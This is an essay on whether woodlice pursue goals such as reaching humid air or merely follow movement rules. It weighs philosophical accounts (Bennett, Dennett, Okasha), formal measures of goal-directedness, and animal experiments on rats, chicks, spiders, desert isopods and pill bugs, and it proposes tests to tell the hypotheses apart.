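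Besides counting, we can vary the conditions until the goal and the mechanical rule predict different behaviour, as Bennett's 1983 paper recommends. Suppose that an animal runs from a certain smell, which usually comes from leopards. We can test this by giving it other evidence of leopards and putting it where running would not help. If it still avoids leopards, the goal explains something that the rule about the smell does not.

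Some existing experiments on woodlice come close to this, and the results are mixed. *Porcellio scaber* stayed in contact with one another on thoroughly wet plaster, where doing so could save little water. They also steer away from a lamp on a bare table, even though this won't take them anywhere damp. In both cases the animals followed the usual cue when it no longer had its usual benefit. But drying out strengthens the response to humidity and can reverse the response to light. A list of movement rules would have to include these two changes separately, whereas a goal of losing less water gives a reason to expect both.

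### Could it be a coincidence?

Bennett later decided that the unity condition was not enough. He imagines Joe, who hates about forty cities, each for a different reason. By coincidence, they are exactly the cities he knows that have a ward system of government. "Joe hates cities with wards" summarizes these facts, but it doesn't explain why he hates Detroit or give us any reason to expect him to hate the next such city he visits. Similarly, an animal could have many mechanisms that happened to get it food.

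To explain anything, a goal must let us predict behaviour that we haven't yet seen. Bennett thinks evolution can make this possible. If an animal inherited many mechanisms because they got its ancestors food, then finding some of them gives us reason to expect others. Learning from experience can also make it possible, but Bennett doesn't require both. He allows that animals with a rich set of fixed responses could have goals, although he bets that no such animals exist. So on his view, it doesn't count against woodlice having goals if their responses to dry air are unlearned.

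If woodlice aim to save water, they should cluster more in warmer air at the same relative humidity, and they do. *Porcellio scaber* should also keep a straighter course in dangerous heat, so as to get away, but in the maze its turns became almost random. The heat may simply have impaired the animals. The unity condition therefore gives weak support for saving water as a goal of woodlice, and hardly any for humid places as a goal.

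Looking for a target inside the animal would give a different verdict. A cruise control has a set point, but nobody has found one for humidity in a woodlouse. Yet a cruise control would fail Bennett's unity test for the same reason as a thermostat, so anyone who thinks that cruise controls have goals and woodlice don't is relying on something other than unity.

### Dennett's stance

The philosopher Daniel Dennett was less interested in separating real goals from apparent ones. *Intentional Systems* (1971) discusses systems whose behaviour we can sometimes explain and predict by attributing beliefs and desires to them. We take the *intentional stance* towards something when we treat it as a rational agent and work out what such an agent would do. We take the *physical stance* when we predict its behaviour from its physical makeup and the laws of physics.

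Dennett held that we decide on pragmatic grounds whether something is an intentional system, without asking whether it "really" has beliefs (quoted in Stephen Stich, *Dennett on Intentional Systems*, 2011). His later essay *True Believers* contrasts the view that having a belief is like having a virus, which is a fact about what is inside a person, with the view that it is more like having talent or style, which depends on interpretation. On Dennett's approach, once we know how useful it is to treat woodlice as if they want humid air, it is a mistake to look for a further fact about whether they really do.

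Treating humid places as a woodlouse's goal is surprisingly useful, because woodlice move roughly as a rational agent would if it wanted humid air but could sense only the air around it. In dry air, such an agent would keep moving, follow a fairly straight course to avoid searching the same ground twice, turn back if the air got drier, and stop once it found somewhere humid.

The stance is less helpful when someone leads a woodlouse in circles across a table by moving a lamp. We could say that the animal believes darkness means damp, but Bennett warns against this kind of repair because we can explain any action if we can choose a new belief and desire for it. We could say that an animal climbed a tree because it wanted to get warm and thought there was a fire at the top, or because it was hungry and thought the top was edible. Bennett's remedy is to assume that an animal's basic desires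 change slowly or for reasons we can observe, and to connect its beliefs to what it can sense. Even with these limits, the stance does not predict some things that the movement rule does, such as what share of the animals will be in the humid half.

Bennett (1993), in *Comments on Dennett from a Cautious Ally*, accepts much of Dennett's approach but objects to its treatment of thermostats. Dennett was willing to say that a thermostat closed its switch because it wanted the room to be at 65 degrees and thought this would warm it. Bennett agrees that the comparison with animals is instructive. But he thinks we need a justification for talking about beliefs and desires, and that Dennett often writes as if we were free to do so whenever we like. The unity condition would supply that justification, and thermostats would then not count as having beliefs or desires.

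Bennett and Dennett disagree less than they seem to. Bennett points out that Dennett also believes there is a fact about whether something's behaviour has the right sort of pattern, and that Dennett lets a simple enough mechanical explanation count against talk of beliefs. Bennett would drop the word "stance" because it makes goals sound more optional than Dennett thinks they are. Both have reason to say that a goal adds little to the speed rule alone. They would differ over whether attributing a goal to the woodlice is false or just not worth doing.

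Dennett and Bennett also disagree about mistakes. Suppose an animal catches flies but sometimes eats bits of bark that blow past. It might wrongly think the bark is a fly, or correctly think it has caught something small and dark. To decide between these, Dennett would ask what evolution selected the behaviour for. Bennett thinks we can look at what else the animal does. If it catches flies in other ways but passes up other chances to eat bark, it was probably after flies. We could ask in the same way whether a woodlouse under dark but dry cardboard has made a mistake. *Oniscus* tends to move towards light after drying out, which is some evidence that it was not after darkness alone.

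### Seeing goals in woodlice

We could also be reading the goal into the animals. Okasha suggests that processes seem purposeful to us when they look like the work of something consciously pursuing an end, or of something designed with an end in mind.

We can react this way even if the cause of the process is nothing like wanting. The tendency to see purposes may have evolved because it helped people survive, and scientists presumably have it too.

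Woodlice could easily trigger this reaction. They rush about in dry air, as a person might when escaping danger, and then settle together somewhere damp. If they had no legs and drifted slowly to the same places, we might be less inclined to say that they were looking for anything. Explaining why we see goals shows that a strong impression of purpose is poor evidence by itself. It doesn't show that there are no goals, just as seeing faces in clouds doesn't mean that every face we see is imaginary.

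The entomologist J. S. Kennedy gave a stronger warning in 1992. According to Okasha, Kennedy thought it was anthropomorphic to attribute any conscious mental state to other animals, and that the evidence never justified doing so. If Kennedy was right, we should not say that a woodlouse feels desperate for moisture. But it could still have a goal in Bennett's sense, because Bennett distinguishes having a goal from having a desire, and neither he nor Mayr requires an animal to be conscious of its goal.

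Okasha doesn't think every attribution of goals to animals is anthropomorphic. Human behaviour often results from mental representations, and other animals have evolved from the same ancestors and often have similar nervous systems. He also thinks Dennett may well be right that there is no sharp line between real and as-if beliefs and desires, but there can still be clear cases of each. Okasha adds that no experiment on behaviour could detect a difference that could never affect how an animal behaves.

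### Where the agent ends

The physicist Inés Samengo (2017), in *The role of the observer in goal-directed behavior*, gives the observer a larger role. She notes that a goal-directed process leads from many possible starting states to a few final ones. A football, for example, can start anywhere on the pitch, but it ends up in the goal. The system's *entropy* therefore falls. Roughly, entropy measures how much we would still have to learn to know exactly what state a system is in. Samengo argues that whenever a system's entropy falls, we can treat its final states as a goal.

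She illustrates this with a version of Maxwell's demon, a thought experiment in which a demon controls a door between two chambers of gas. The demon lets molecules pass from right to left but not back, so eventually all the gas is on the left. If the system is the gas alone, its entropy has fallen and we can say that it "wants" to shrink. If the system includes the demon, whose memory now records where the molecules came from, the entropy hasn't changed. Whether there is a goal therefore depends on where the observer draws the boundary of the agent.

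When woodlice turn back from drier air, the border in a choice chamber resembles the door operated by Maxwell's demon, because most animals can cross it only into the humid half. The speed rule has no such door, but it also reduces the entropy of the animals' positions. If a walker is equally likely to be in either half, we need one bit of information to know which half it is in. If the probability that it is in the humid half rises to 83 per cent, we need only 0.65 bits on average. Entropy does not fall overall if we also count the food that the animals burn and the heat that they give off.

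The starting positions matter too. If an experimenter starts every animal in the humid half, the uncertainty about which half an animal is in rises from zero to 0.65 bits. The animals follow the same rule as before, yet in this trial they spread out, and we would have no reason to call the humid half their goal. But Samengo requires that the starting state can vary, so she could reply that one such trial doesn't count.

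This account doesn't separate goals from mere outcomes, since raindrops also go from many places to few. Samengo accepts that any local fall in entropy is enough for an observer to see an agent, but adds that observers don't always find it worthwhile to do so. If the demon works only on weekdays, "the gas wants to shrink" is a poor guide to what the gas will do on weekends. "Woodlice want humid air" similarly needs an exception for *Cylisticus* in saturated air.

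It also doesn't follow that goals are entirely up to us. Even if we choose to track only where the woodlice are, whether they then collect in one half doesn't depend on our choice.

### Scoring a goal

In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) use Dennett's idea to try to measure how well a goal fits something's behaviour. They describe a moving object either as a "device", which has a set response to each input, or as an "agent", which mostly does what best serves some goal. They calculate how probable the observed path is under each description, averaging over many possible devices and several possible goals. Starting from even odds, they then use Bayes' rule to find the probability that the object is an agent.

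They tried this with a triangle moving around a grid that contained walls and four coloured balloons:

| Path of the triangle | Probability that it is an agent |
|---|---|
| Runs in circles for 25 steps | 0.00 |
| Turns whenever it meets a wall | 0.00 |
| Moves at random for 100 steps | 0.08 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 1.00 |
| Takes 66 steps to reach a balloon that is 36 steps away | 1.00 |

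The test would probably classify a woodlouse that followed only the speed rule as a device. In the dry half, the woodlouse is as likely to walk away from the humid half as towards it, whereas the test assumes that an agent knows the way. If we changed the test to assume that an agent wants humid air but doesn't know where it is, the agent would also walk in dry air and stop in humid air. The two descriptions would then make nearly the same predictions, and the woodlouse would be a borderline case, as Orseau and colleagues think a thermostat is.

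This method doesn't classify something as a device just because it reacts without planning. One part of AlphaGo, a program that plays the board game Go, can choose good moves without searching ahead. Describing it mechanically would take a huge list of numbers, whereas "it wants to win" is short. This is close to Bennett's idea that a goal is worth attributing when it replaces many mechanical rules, but a goal that explained the woodlouse's speed would replace only one rule.

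MacDermott, Fox and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, use a different score. They ask how much better we can predict a system's choices by assuming that it pursues a certain goal, with whatever level of competence fits best, than by assuming that it chooses at random. Their example is a mouse that can go left or right, with cheese on one side. If it goes towards the cheese 80 per cent of the time, its score is

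0.8 × ln 0.8 + 0.2 × ln 0.2 − ln 0.5 = 0.19.

A mouse that always goes towards the cheese scores 0.69, the maximum for a choice between two options. So does a mouse that always avoids it, because we can predict its choices just as well by reversing the goal of getting cheese. A mouse that chooses at random scores zero.

The speed rule's score depends on which choice is being scored. If the choice is whether to head towards the humid half or away from it, a woodlouse following the rule in the dry half chooses at random and scores zero. Suppose instead that the choice is whether to walk or rest during the next second, and the goal is to be in humid air at the end of it. A woodlouse close to the border that walks 80 per cent of the time in dry air and rests 80 per cent of the time in humid air then scores 0.19, the same as the mouse, if walking is equally likely to take it across the border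 from either side.

The driver on the ring road scores even higher, at 0.69, because near the edge of the village, a driver who always goes fast outside it and slowly inside it makes the best choice every time for being in the village.

The score is also of limited use for deciding whether the goal is humid air or its benefits. MacDermott and colleagues prove that if a system's choices affect a later result only through an earlier one, its score for the earlier result is at least as high as its score for the later one. So if walking affected a woodlouse's body water only through the humidity of the air it reached, its score for humid air would be at least as high as its score for body water, even if natural selection had favoured the walking entirely because it saved water.

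Rajcic and Søgaard (2025), in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder*, argue that such scores measure how well a formal model fits a system, and can't reveal an objective property of the system. In one of their examples, a mouse looks for cheese where there is none. Since no route is better than any other, the score can't distinguish searching from wandering. Allee's woodlice in uniformly dry air would also score zero for reaching humid air, whatever they were doing. Rajcic and Søgaard add that it is often unclear how narrowly to define the goal. A mouse might want this piece of cheese, any cheese, or just not to be hungry.

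MacDermott and colleagues largely anticipate this criticism. They warn that the score depends heavily on which variables we choose, and that a low score may only mean that we measured the wrong thing. But a measurement that depends on our choices can still tell us something about the world. A child's height percentile, for example, depends on which children we compare her with, but it still tells us something about her height. Once we choose to look at walking and resting near the border, the score of 0.19 is a fact about what the woodlouse does. But the driver's 0.69 is just as much a fact about what the driver does, even though the driver has no interest in the village.

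## Which experiments separate a goal from a movement rule?

We could put woodlice in situations where an animal trying to reach humid air would behave differently from one only following a movement rule. Similarly, we could test whether the driver on the ring road wants to be in the village by closing the road into it. A driver who wanted to be there would look for another way in, while one only obeying the speed limits would follow the diversion and drive on.

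### Three hypotheses

To design such experiments, we need definite hypotheses about why woodlice gather in humid air:

- Speed rule: how fast a woodlouse walks and how long it rests depend only on its present condition and the air around it now. It turns at random and retains nothing about where it has been.
- Comparison rule: the woodlouse retains a trace of how humid the air was a moment ago, and turns more readily when the air is getting drier. In its pure form, this rule affects turning but not speed.
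- Represented goal: something inside the woodlouse stands for being in a humid place, as a condition to bring about, and the woodlouse moves as it does because this is likely to bring it about.

The hypothesis that woodlice represent humid places as goals predicts very little by itself. Someone who wants a coffee in a strange city may wander about just like someone who doesn't. To get definite predictions, we also have to assume that a woodlouse can remember where a humid place was and learn what its own movements lead to. A woodlouse that fails a test may therefore have the goal but lack the memory or the ability to learn.

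The hypotheses are also compatible with each other. A woodlouse could run faster in dry air, turn back when the air gets drier, and have humid places as a goal.

### Six tests

| Test | Speed rule | Comparison rule | Represented goal, with memory and learning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Record headings in a humidity gradient | Turns equally often whichever way it is heading | Turns less often when heading for the humid end | Sets off for the humid end if it knows the place |
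| Keep the air dry everywhere | Runs about at random | Walks as it would in uniformly humid air | Searches, especially where it last found humid air |
| Move it after it has found a humid place | Sets off in any direction | Sets off in any direction | Heads for where the humid place should be |
| Block its route to a humid place it knows | Gets round only by chance | Gets round only by chance, unless it can sense a gradient | Finds a way round, even one that starts in the wrong direction |
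| Wet it beforehand | Responds less, if the dryness of its body affects the rule | Responds less, if the dryness of its body affects the rule | Responds less, because it needs humid air less |
| Make running dry the air and standing still moisten it | Keeps running, unless it happens to rest for long enough | Keeps turning back, but doesn't learn to stop | Learns to stand still |

In the gradient, we need to measure how soon woodlice turn, not just count how many are heading each way, because once their distribution is steady, equal numbers pass each point in both directions under any rule. But a woodlouse with a goal might also compare the air from moment to moment to find its way in an unfamiliar chamber. The most informative heading is the first one it takes in a chamber it knows, before it can compare anything.

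A comparison rule can't explain the frantic running of Allee's woodlice in uniformly dry air, because the air never gets better or worse. The speed rule and a search for humid air can both explain it, but they may produce paths of different shapes. A woodlouse that remembers where it last found humid air should keep returning to that area, while random running isn't centred on that area.

For the displacement test, an experimenter could let a woodlouse settle in a damp spot and walk out again, then carry it to one side. If it recognises its surroundings, it may head straight back to the damp spot. If it keeps track of its own steps, it won't have registered being carried, so it should miss the damp spot by the distance it was carried. This miss would be better evidence that it remembers a place than a successful return, because nothing in the air at the wrong spot could have attracted it.

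A barrier can make a woodlouse seem to have a goal when it doesn't, because turn alternation puts the animal back on its old course after a forced turn, even if it wasn't heading anywhere. A better barrier would require the animal to make two left turns in a row to reach the damp spot.

In the chamber where running dries the air, a woodlouse following the speed rule would tend to keep running, because dry air makes it run and running keeps the air dry. But if it happened to rest long enough, the air would get moister and keep it at rest, so finding it motionless wouldn't show that humid air is its goal. We would have to see whether it stops sooner from one trial to the next, while the air is still dry. Tiredness could also make it stop sooner, so a second woodlouse should get the same air at the same moments, whatever it does. If only the woodlouse that controls its own air learns to stop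 sooner, neither the air nor tiredness can easily explain the difference.

### Why the usual results fit all three

Most woodlice end up in the humid half of a chamber under any of these hypotheses. Either movement rule can gather them there, and the same share could be there if woodlice had humid air as a goal but sometimes left to look for food.

A weaker response in a wet woodlouse would not show that it has a goal, because a movement rule can also depend on the state of the animal's body. Wetting the animal could therefore weaken the response under any of the three hypotheses. A weaker response would exclude only a rule that ignores the animal's body, and the stronger response after drying out already counts against such a rule.

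### Rats and spoiled food

Experiments on rats suggest a better way to use a change in what an animal needs. The psychologist Anthony Dickinson proposed two criteria for distinguishing goal-directed actions from habits. As Okasha reports them:

- The *goal criterion* requires the action to be sensitive to whether its outcome is currently a goal for the animal.
- The *instrumental criterion* requires the action to be sensitive to the causal relationship between the action and the reward.

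In 1981 Christopher Adams and Dickinson tested the goal criterion. They trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet, and gave them another kind free. Then they made some rats ill after they ate the earned pellets, and others ill after they ate the free ones. When the rats could press the lever again, those made ill after eating the earned pellets pressed it less than the others.

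Illness alone could not explain this, because both groups had been ill. The lever delivered no pellets during the test, so the rats couldn't learn from pressing it that it now brought something nasty. They had to combine two things they had learned separately, that pressing brought these pellets and that these pellets were bad. A rat with only the habit of pressing whenever it saw the lever would have kept pressing.

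Rats can develop such a habit. Adams reported in 1982 that after about five times as much training, spoiling the pellets no longer clearly changed how much the rats pressed. So the same movement can be goal-directed in one rat and a habit in another, and watching the rats press before the pellets were spoiled wouldn't have shown which rats had the habit.

An experimenter can test the instrumental criterion by changing what the action brings about. For example, Hammond (1980) trained thirsty rats to press a lever for water, then made water just as likely to arrive when they weren't pressing. The rats still wanted water, but they pressed much less.

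We could adapt the test with spoiled pellets to woodlice, if they can learn their way around a simple maze. Suppose woodlice learn that the left arm leads to humid air and the right arm to food. The experimenter then wets some of them and tests them all with neither humid air nor food in the maze. If they had been turning left in order to reach humid air, the wet ones should now turn left less often, whereas a habit of turning left would not change. This test is much stronger than just wetting a woodlouse and putting it in a choice chamber, because the maze contains no humid air that could affect the animal directly.

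Even so, a negative result would be hard to interpret. *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away* (Heyes and Dickinson, 1995) describes rats that have learned to work for sugar solution while hungry. When they are thirsty instead, they change their behaviour only if they have already tasted the solution and the food pellets while thirsty. Without that experience, they seem not to know that the solution is good for thirst. A woodlouse might similarly have to find out what humid air is like while it is already wet before it changes its behaviour.

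A positive result would show only that humid air was the goal of a learned turn. The woodlouse's unlearned running in dry air could still be just a response to dryness.

### Is the instrumental criterion too strict?

Okasha and several other philosophers think an animal could act on something like a belief and a desire without being able to reason "if I did this, I would get that". To reason that way, an animal needs to learn how its rewards depend on its actions. But an animal that could never learn to press a lever to open its nest might still want to be in the nest, have a fairly accurate record of where it is, and walk there.

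Okasha suggests that behaviour should instead count as goal-directed when it is so flexible, complex and apparently intelligent that no other explanation is feasible. He admits that this is vaguer, and doesn't expect anyone to find fully explicit criteria. Explanations without goals are feasible for nearly everything experimenters have seen woodlice do in dry and humid air.

Heyes and Dickinson defend the stricter approach. They point out that evolution can make behaviour look rational under natural conditions even if the animal doesn't reason, so they propose testing the animal where its actions no longer have their natural effects. The chamber where running dries the air is meant to provide such a test, and a psychologist has built something similar for chicks.

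### Food that runs away

In *An approach through the looking-glass*, Hershberger (1986) put 40 hungry chicks, one at a time, in a straight runway with a food cup they had already learned to eat from. Whenever a chick moved, the cup moved in the same direction. For 20 of the chicks, the cup moved half as far as the chick did, so they could catch it by walking further than usual. For the other 20, it moved twice as far as the chick did.

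These 20 chicks had to walk away from the food to get it. If the cup was 7 centimetres ahead and a chick walked 7 centimetres towards it, the cup moved 14 centimetres in the same direction and ended up 14 centimetres ahead. If the chick walked 7 centimetres away from the cup, the cup followed at twice the speed and caught up.

In half of each group only the cup moved, and in the other half everything the chick could see moved with it. The chicks had ten trials a day for ten days, with a minute to reach the cup each time:

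| What moved with the chick | Cup moved half as far | Cup moved twice as far |
|---|---|---|
| Only the cup | 99% of trials successful | 35% of trials successful |
| Everything in view | 94% of trials successful | 22% of trials successful |

The chicks in the right-hand column kept chasing the food away. When Hershberger switched off the mechanism on the last day, they reached the cup in at least 97 per cent of trials, so they were not too weak or confused to use the runway. Some chicks for which only the cup moved learned to walk to a piece of shiny tape on the wall, at the spot where they and the cup would meet. But as they got better at this, they began to turn towards the cup too soon, which sent it away again, and they ended up running back and forth after it.

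One chick succeeded in 54 of its last 60 trials, even though everything in view moved twice as far as it did. It stepped sideways with its head up until the tape above the cup was straight ahead, then lowered its head and ate. If it lowered its head too early, it chased the cup away, as the other chicks did.

These results are compatible with the chicks having a goal. Hershberger thought that a chick intends to see the food getting closer, and that its legs then move automatically to reduce the difference between what it sees and what it intends to see. When the experiment reverses the effect of walking, these movements increase the difference instead. On this view, the chicks had a goal but couldn't change how they pursued it. If woodlice failed to learn to stand still in the chamber where running dries the air, they might have the same problem.

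Allen and Bekoff, critics of an earlier paper by Heyes and Dickinson, suggested that the chicks might have kept believing that approaching the cup would get them food, because about 30 per cent of their trials ended in success. Heyes and Dickinson replied that such beliefs would not explain the cycles of stopping and restarting that often occur in such experiments. In their example, a pigeon had learned that a small visual signal meant food was coming, and pecked at the signal. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the pigeon pecked. It gradually stopped pecking, so the signal was again followed by food, and the pecking resumed. The pigeon went through this cycle twice in 40 trials.

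The pigeon apparently pecked because the signal was associated with food, regardless of what pecking led to. Getting food without pecking made it start pecking again, though this should have weakened any belief that pecking brought food. A woodlouse might similarly start running whenever the air dried out, no matter how often standing still had made the air humid again.

### Spiders, wasps and stories about stupidity

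An experiment can also show that an impressive action has a simpler cause than it seemed to. The hunting spider *Portia*, for example, chooses its direction by looking for horizontal lines, though it appears to plan its detours. Okasha concludes that explaining its route by beliefs and desires would have made it harder to understand how the spider finds it.

But later work makes *Portia* look cleverer again. In 2016 Fiona Cross and Robert Jackson put *Portia* and related spiders on a tower from which they could see two boxes, one with prey in it. To reach the prey, a spider had to climb down, losing sight of the prey, and choose between two walkways. The spiders took the walkway that led to the prey more often than the other. A rule about the lines in view may help to explain how they chose a route from the tower, but they must also have retained something about the route or the prey after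 they climbed down.

*The Sphex story* (Keijzer, 2013) gives another reason not to draw conclusions too quickly from a single failure. Digger wasps of the genus *Sphex* leave a paralysed cricket at the entrance to their burrow while they go inside. If someone moves the cricket a few inches away, the wasp brings it back to the entrance and goes inside again without it. Philosophers and cognitive scientists have often repeated a story in which the wasp does this forty times and never learns to pull the cricket straight in.

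The naturalist Henri Fabre did see this, and described it in 1879. But when he repeated the test on another colony of the same species, the wasps dragged the cricket straight in after two or three attempts. Later observers also got mixed results. So if a few woodlice kept running in a chamber where running dried the air, we should test woodlice from other places before saying that the species can't learn to stop.

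### The woodlouse that goes home

The best evidence that a woodlouse can head for a place it can't sense comes from *Hemilepistus reaumuri*, a species that lives in the dry parts of North Africa and Asia Minor. *Comparative Studies on the Social Behaviour of the Desert Isopod Hemilepistus reaumuri* (Linsenmair, 1984) explains that these animals could hardly survive a summer day without a burrow. They can dig new burrows only in spring, because the soil later becomes too dry and hard. Other woodlice will take an unguarded burrow, so males and females form lasting pairs in which one partner can stand guard while the other looks for food.

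The woodlouse that goes out has to find its way back to an entrance about 12 millimetres wide, which it can't detect until its antennae touch it. Neither a speed rule nor comparing the air from moment to moment would help much.

In the 1980s, the biologist G. Hoffmann reported that *Hemilepistus* finds its way home mainly by *path integration*. The animal keeps track of the directions and distances it has walked, and these give it the direction and distance home. The method isn't very precise, and took the animals straight to the entrance in only about 12 per cent of observed returns. But each family builds a ring of droppings around its burrow, roughly 10 centimetres from the entrance. Returning animals reached this ring about six times as often as they reached the entrance directly, and could then find the entrance fairly quickly. Without the ring, they had to walk about five times as far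 to find the burrow from the same distance.

If the woodlouse misses both the entrance and the ring, it starts searching. Hoffmann calculated the best way to search, given the usual size of the animal's errors and its chance of noticing the ring when it passes nearby. The woodlice's paths were close to this. According to Merkle, Knaden and Wehner, in *Uncertainty about nest position influences systematic search strategies in desert ants*, woodlice also search a wider area after a longer trip, which makes sense because errors in path integration add up as an animal walks. Desert ants also search more widely after longer trips, and they regularly return to where their nest should be before setting off in a new direction.

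The search can still follow a rule. In *Elements of a Systematic Search in Animal Behavior and Model Simulations*, Alt (1995) reproduced its loops and meanders with equations for how quickly the animal turns, including a random element, and explained some of its features by the animal's ability to integrate its path and compensate for changes of direction. So a good mathematical rule for the movement doesn't show that the animal has no represented goal, because the rule may include a record of where the animal is going, although the speed rule for humid air does not.

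The path record of *Hemilepistus* fits the definition of a representation well. It stands for the position of the burrow, it is often slightly wrong, and the animal uses it to get home. The animal also has to keep the record while walking away from the burrow to find food, so the record alone doesn't make it go home. Something else must determine when the woodlouse heads back, which makes it more like an animal with separate states for what it wants and where to find it.

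Going home may require only a record that the animal tries to reduce to zero, without a separate representation of the goal. Collett and Wehner describe a clearer case of a goal in desert ants, which can also use path integration to return to a place where they found food. To do this, an ant must recall the value its path record had at the food and compare it with the present value. The difference gives the direction to go. The ant can therefore have different destinations without any change to how it walks or measures distance, just as the cruise control can have different target speeds. The experiments on *Hemilepistus* concern only trips home, so they don't show whether it can do this too.

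Fiddler crabs, which are also crustaceans, have passed versions of the displacement and barrier tests. *Mechanisms of homing in the fiddler crab Uca rapax* reports that when experimenters moved foraging crabs sideways, the crabs walked in the direction and for the distance that would have taken them to their burrow if nobody had moved them. When the experimenters covered the entrance, the crabs went to the right place and started to search. When a barrier stood between a crab and its burrow, the crab still pointed its body towards the burrow as accurately as before.

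*Hemilepistus* heads for a particular burrow, not humid air in general. Linsenmair calls its behaviour very unusual among isopods, so it would be rash to assume that *Porcellio* can do the same. But it is no longer plausible that woodlice as a group are too simple to represent a destination.

### Pill bugs in a very long maze

The psychologist Tohru Moriyama has argued that pill bugs can make decisions. In *Decision-Making and Turn Alternation in Pill Bugs (Armadillidium Vulgare)* (1999), Moriyama used turntables to send 12 pill bugs through 100 T-junctions a day for two days. Turn alternation normally helps a pill bug get away from dry places, but in this bright, endless maze it made the animals lose more water. Three alternated nearly all the time, and four did so less reliably. The other five alternated more and more at first, then abruptly less.

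On the third day, the pill bugs kept running into dead ends. One section of the maze had a rough wooden wall that they could climb. All five animals in the last group climbed it and got out, but only one of the other seven did. Two of 18 pill bugs new to the maze climbed out. Moriyama concluded that the five had given up turn alternation because it wasn't working, and had then found a new way to escape.

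The difference in climbing is striking, but there are two problems with how Moriyama identified the five animals. Each animal had two alternation scores, one for each direction, and Moriyama used whichever showed the rise. Moriyama also measured the rise from the start of the experiment to the first time the score reached its maximum. A series that ends at its highest point will often seem to rise, even if it varies only by chance.

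A simpler explanation for the climbing is that some pill bugs may just vary their movements more than others. They would break the pattern of alternating turns more often and would also be more likely to end up on the rough wall. Random variation can be adaptive, although Moriyama argues otherwise, because a trapped animal that tries different movements at random is more likely to escape than one that keeps repeating the same few.

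Moriyama considered another explanation, that the climbers were full of water and climbed to dry out, as woodlice sometimes do in saturated air. In that case, the untrained pill bugs should have climbed just as often, and they didn't. This is a reasonable reply, but two days in the maze could still have had other effects, such as making the animals more restless without teaching them anything about escape.

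A later experiment has similar difficulties. Moriyama, Kojima and Sakuma (2008), in *Active Antennal Searching Suggesting Anticipatory Capability in Pill Bugs (Armadillidium Vulgare)*, put pill bugs on a ring-shaped track surrounded by water, with small obstacles along the middle. The animals walked along the edge of the water, repeatedly touched the obstacles with their antennae, and then climbed onto them. The durations of these contacts followed a power law, with many short contacts and a few very long ones. Many processes that involve no anticipation also produce power laws. An animal that is drawn to solid surfaces and turns away from water could climb an obstacle without foreseeing that it would be safer there.

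*Turn Alternation of the Pill Bug Armadillidium vulgare and Its Adaptive Significance* (Ono and Takagi, 2006) explains pill bugs' turns without assuming that the animals make decisions. The pill bugs followed a wall for longer in a zigzag passage than in a straight one, which suggests that their nervous system has an inborn pattern of turning. They also tended strongly to stay in contact with surfaces. These two tendencies don't obviously explain why five particular animals climbed out of Moriyama's maze, but they could account for much of what pill bugs do in mazes.

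### Tests on ordinary woodlice

Experimenters have kept common woodlice in uniformly dry air and dried them out before testing. The results count against the comparison rule alone, but they don't distinguish a speed rule that depends on the animal's dryness from a represented goal. Nobody seems to have tested whether woodlice in uniformly dry air keep returning to a place that used to be humid.

The gradient test is partly done. Gunn saw woodlice turn back from drier air, so their turning sometimes depends on where they are heading. A gentle gradient has no sharp border to react to, so measuring how often they turn in each direction there would still be useful.

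Wilson came fairly close to the displacement test by swapping the humid and dry air supplies, which moved the humid air instead of the woodlice. But remembering where the humid air had been would not have helped the woodlice find it after the swap.

Nobody seems to have tried the other tests, even in part, with humid air and ordinary woodlice. Many woodlice have gone through mazes with forced turns, but the mazes didn't lead to a humid place they already knew. It also seems that nobody has built a chamber in which a woodlouse's running dries the air, or tested whether wetting a woodlouse changes a route it has learned.

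Displacement is probably the easiest test to try first. An experimenter could let a woodlouse find a small patch of damp plaster on a dry floor, wait until it walks out again, and carry it 20 centimetres to one side. The experimenter should test the animals one at a time and cover the floor with fresh paper for each test. Devigne and colleagues report that woodlice prefer paper marked with woodlouse droppings, and a scent trail could lead an animal back without any memory of the patch.

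If the woodlice set off at random, about one in six would head within 30 degrees of where the patch should be. If seven out of ten did so, the odds against this being chance would be more than 3,000 to one. If they then stopped at the right distance and searched the dry paper there, neither movement rule could explain it. If they set off in all directions, they might still have humid places as a goal but be unable to remember where one was.
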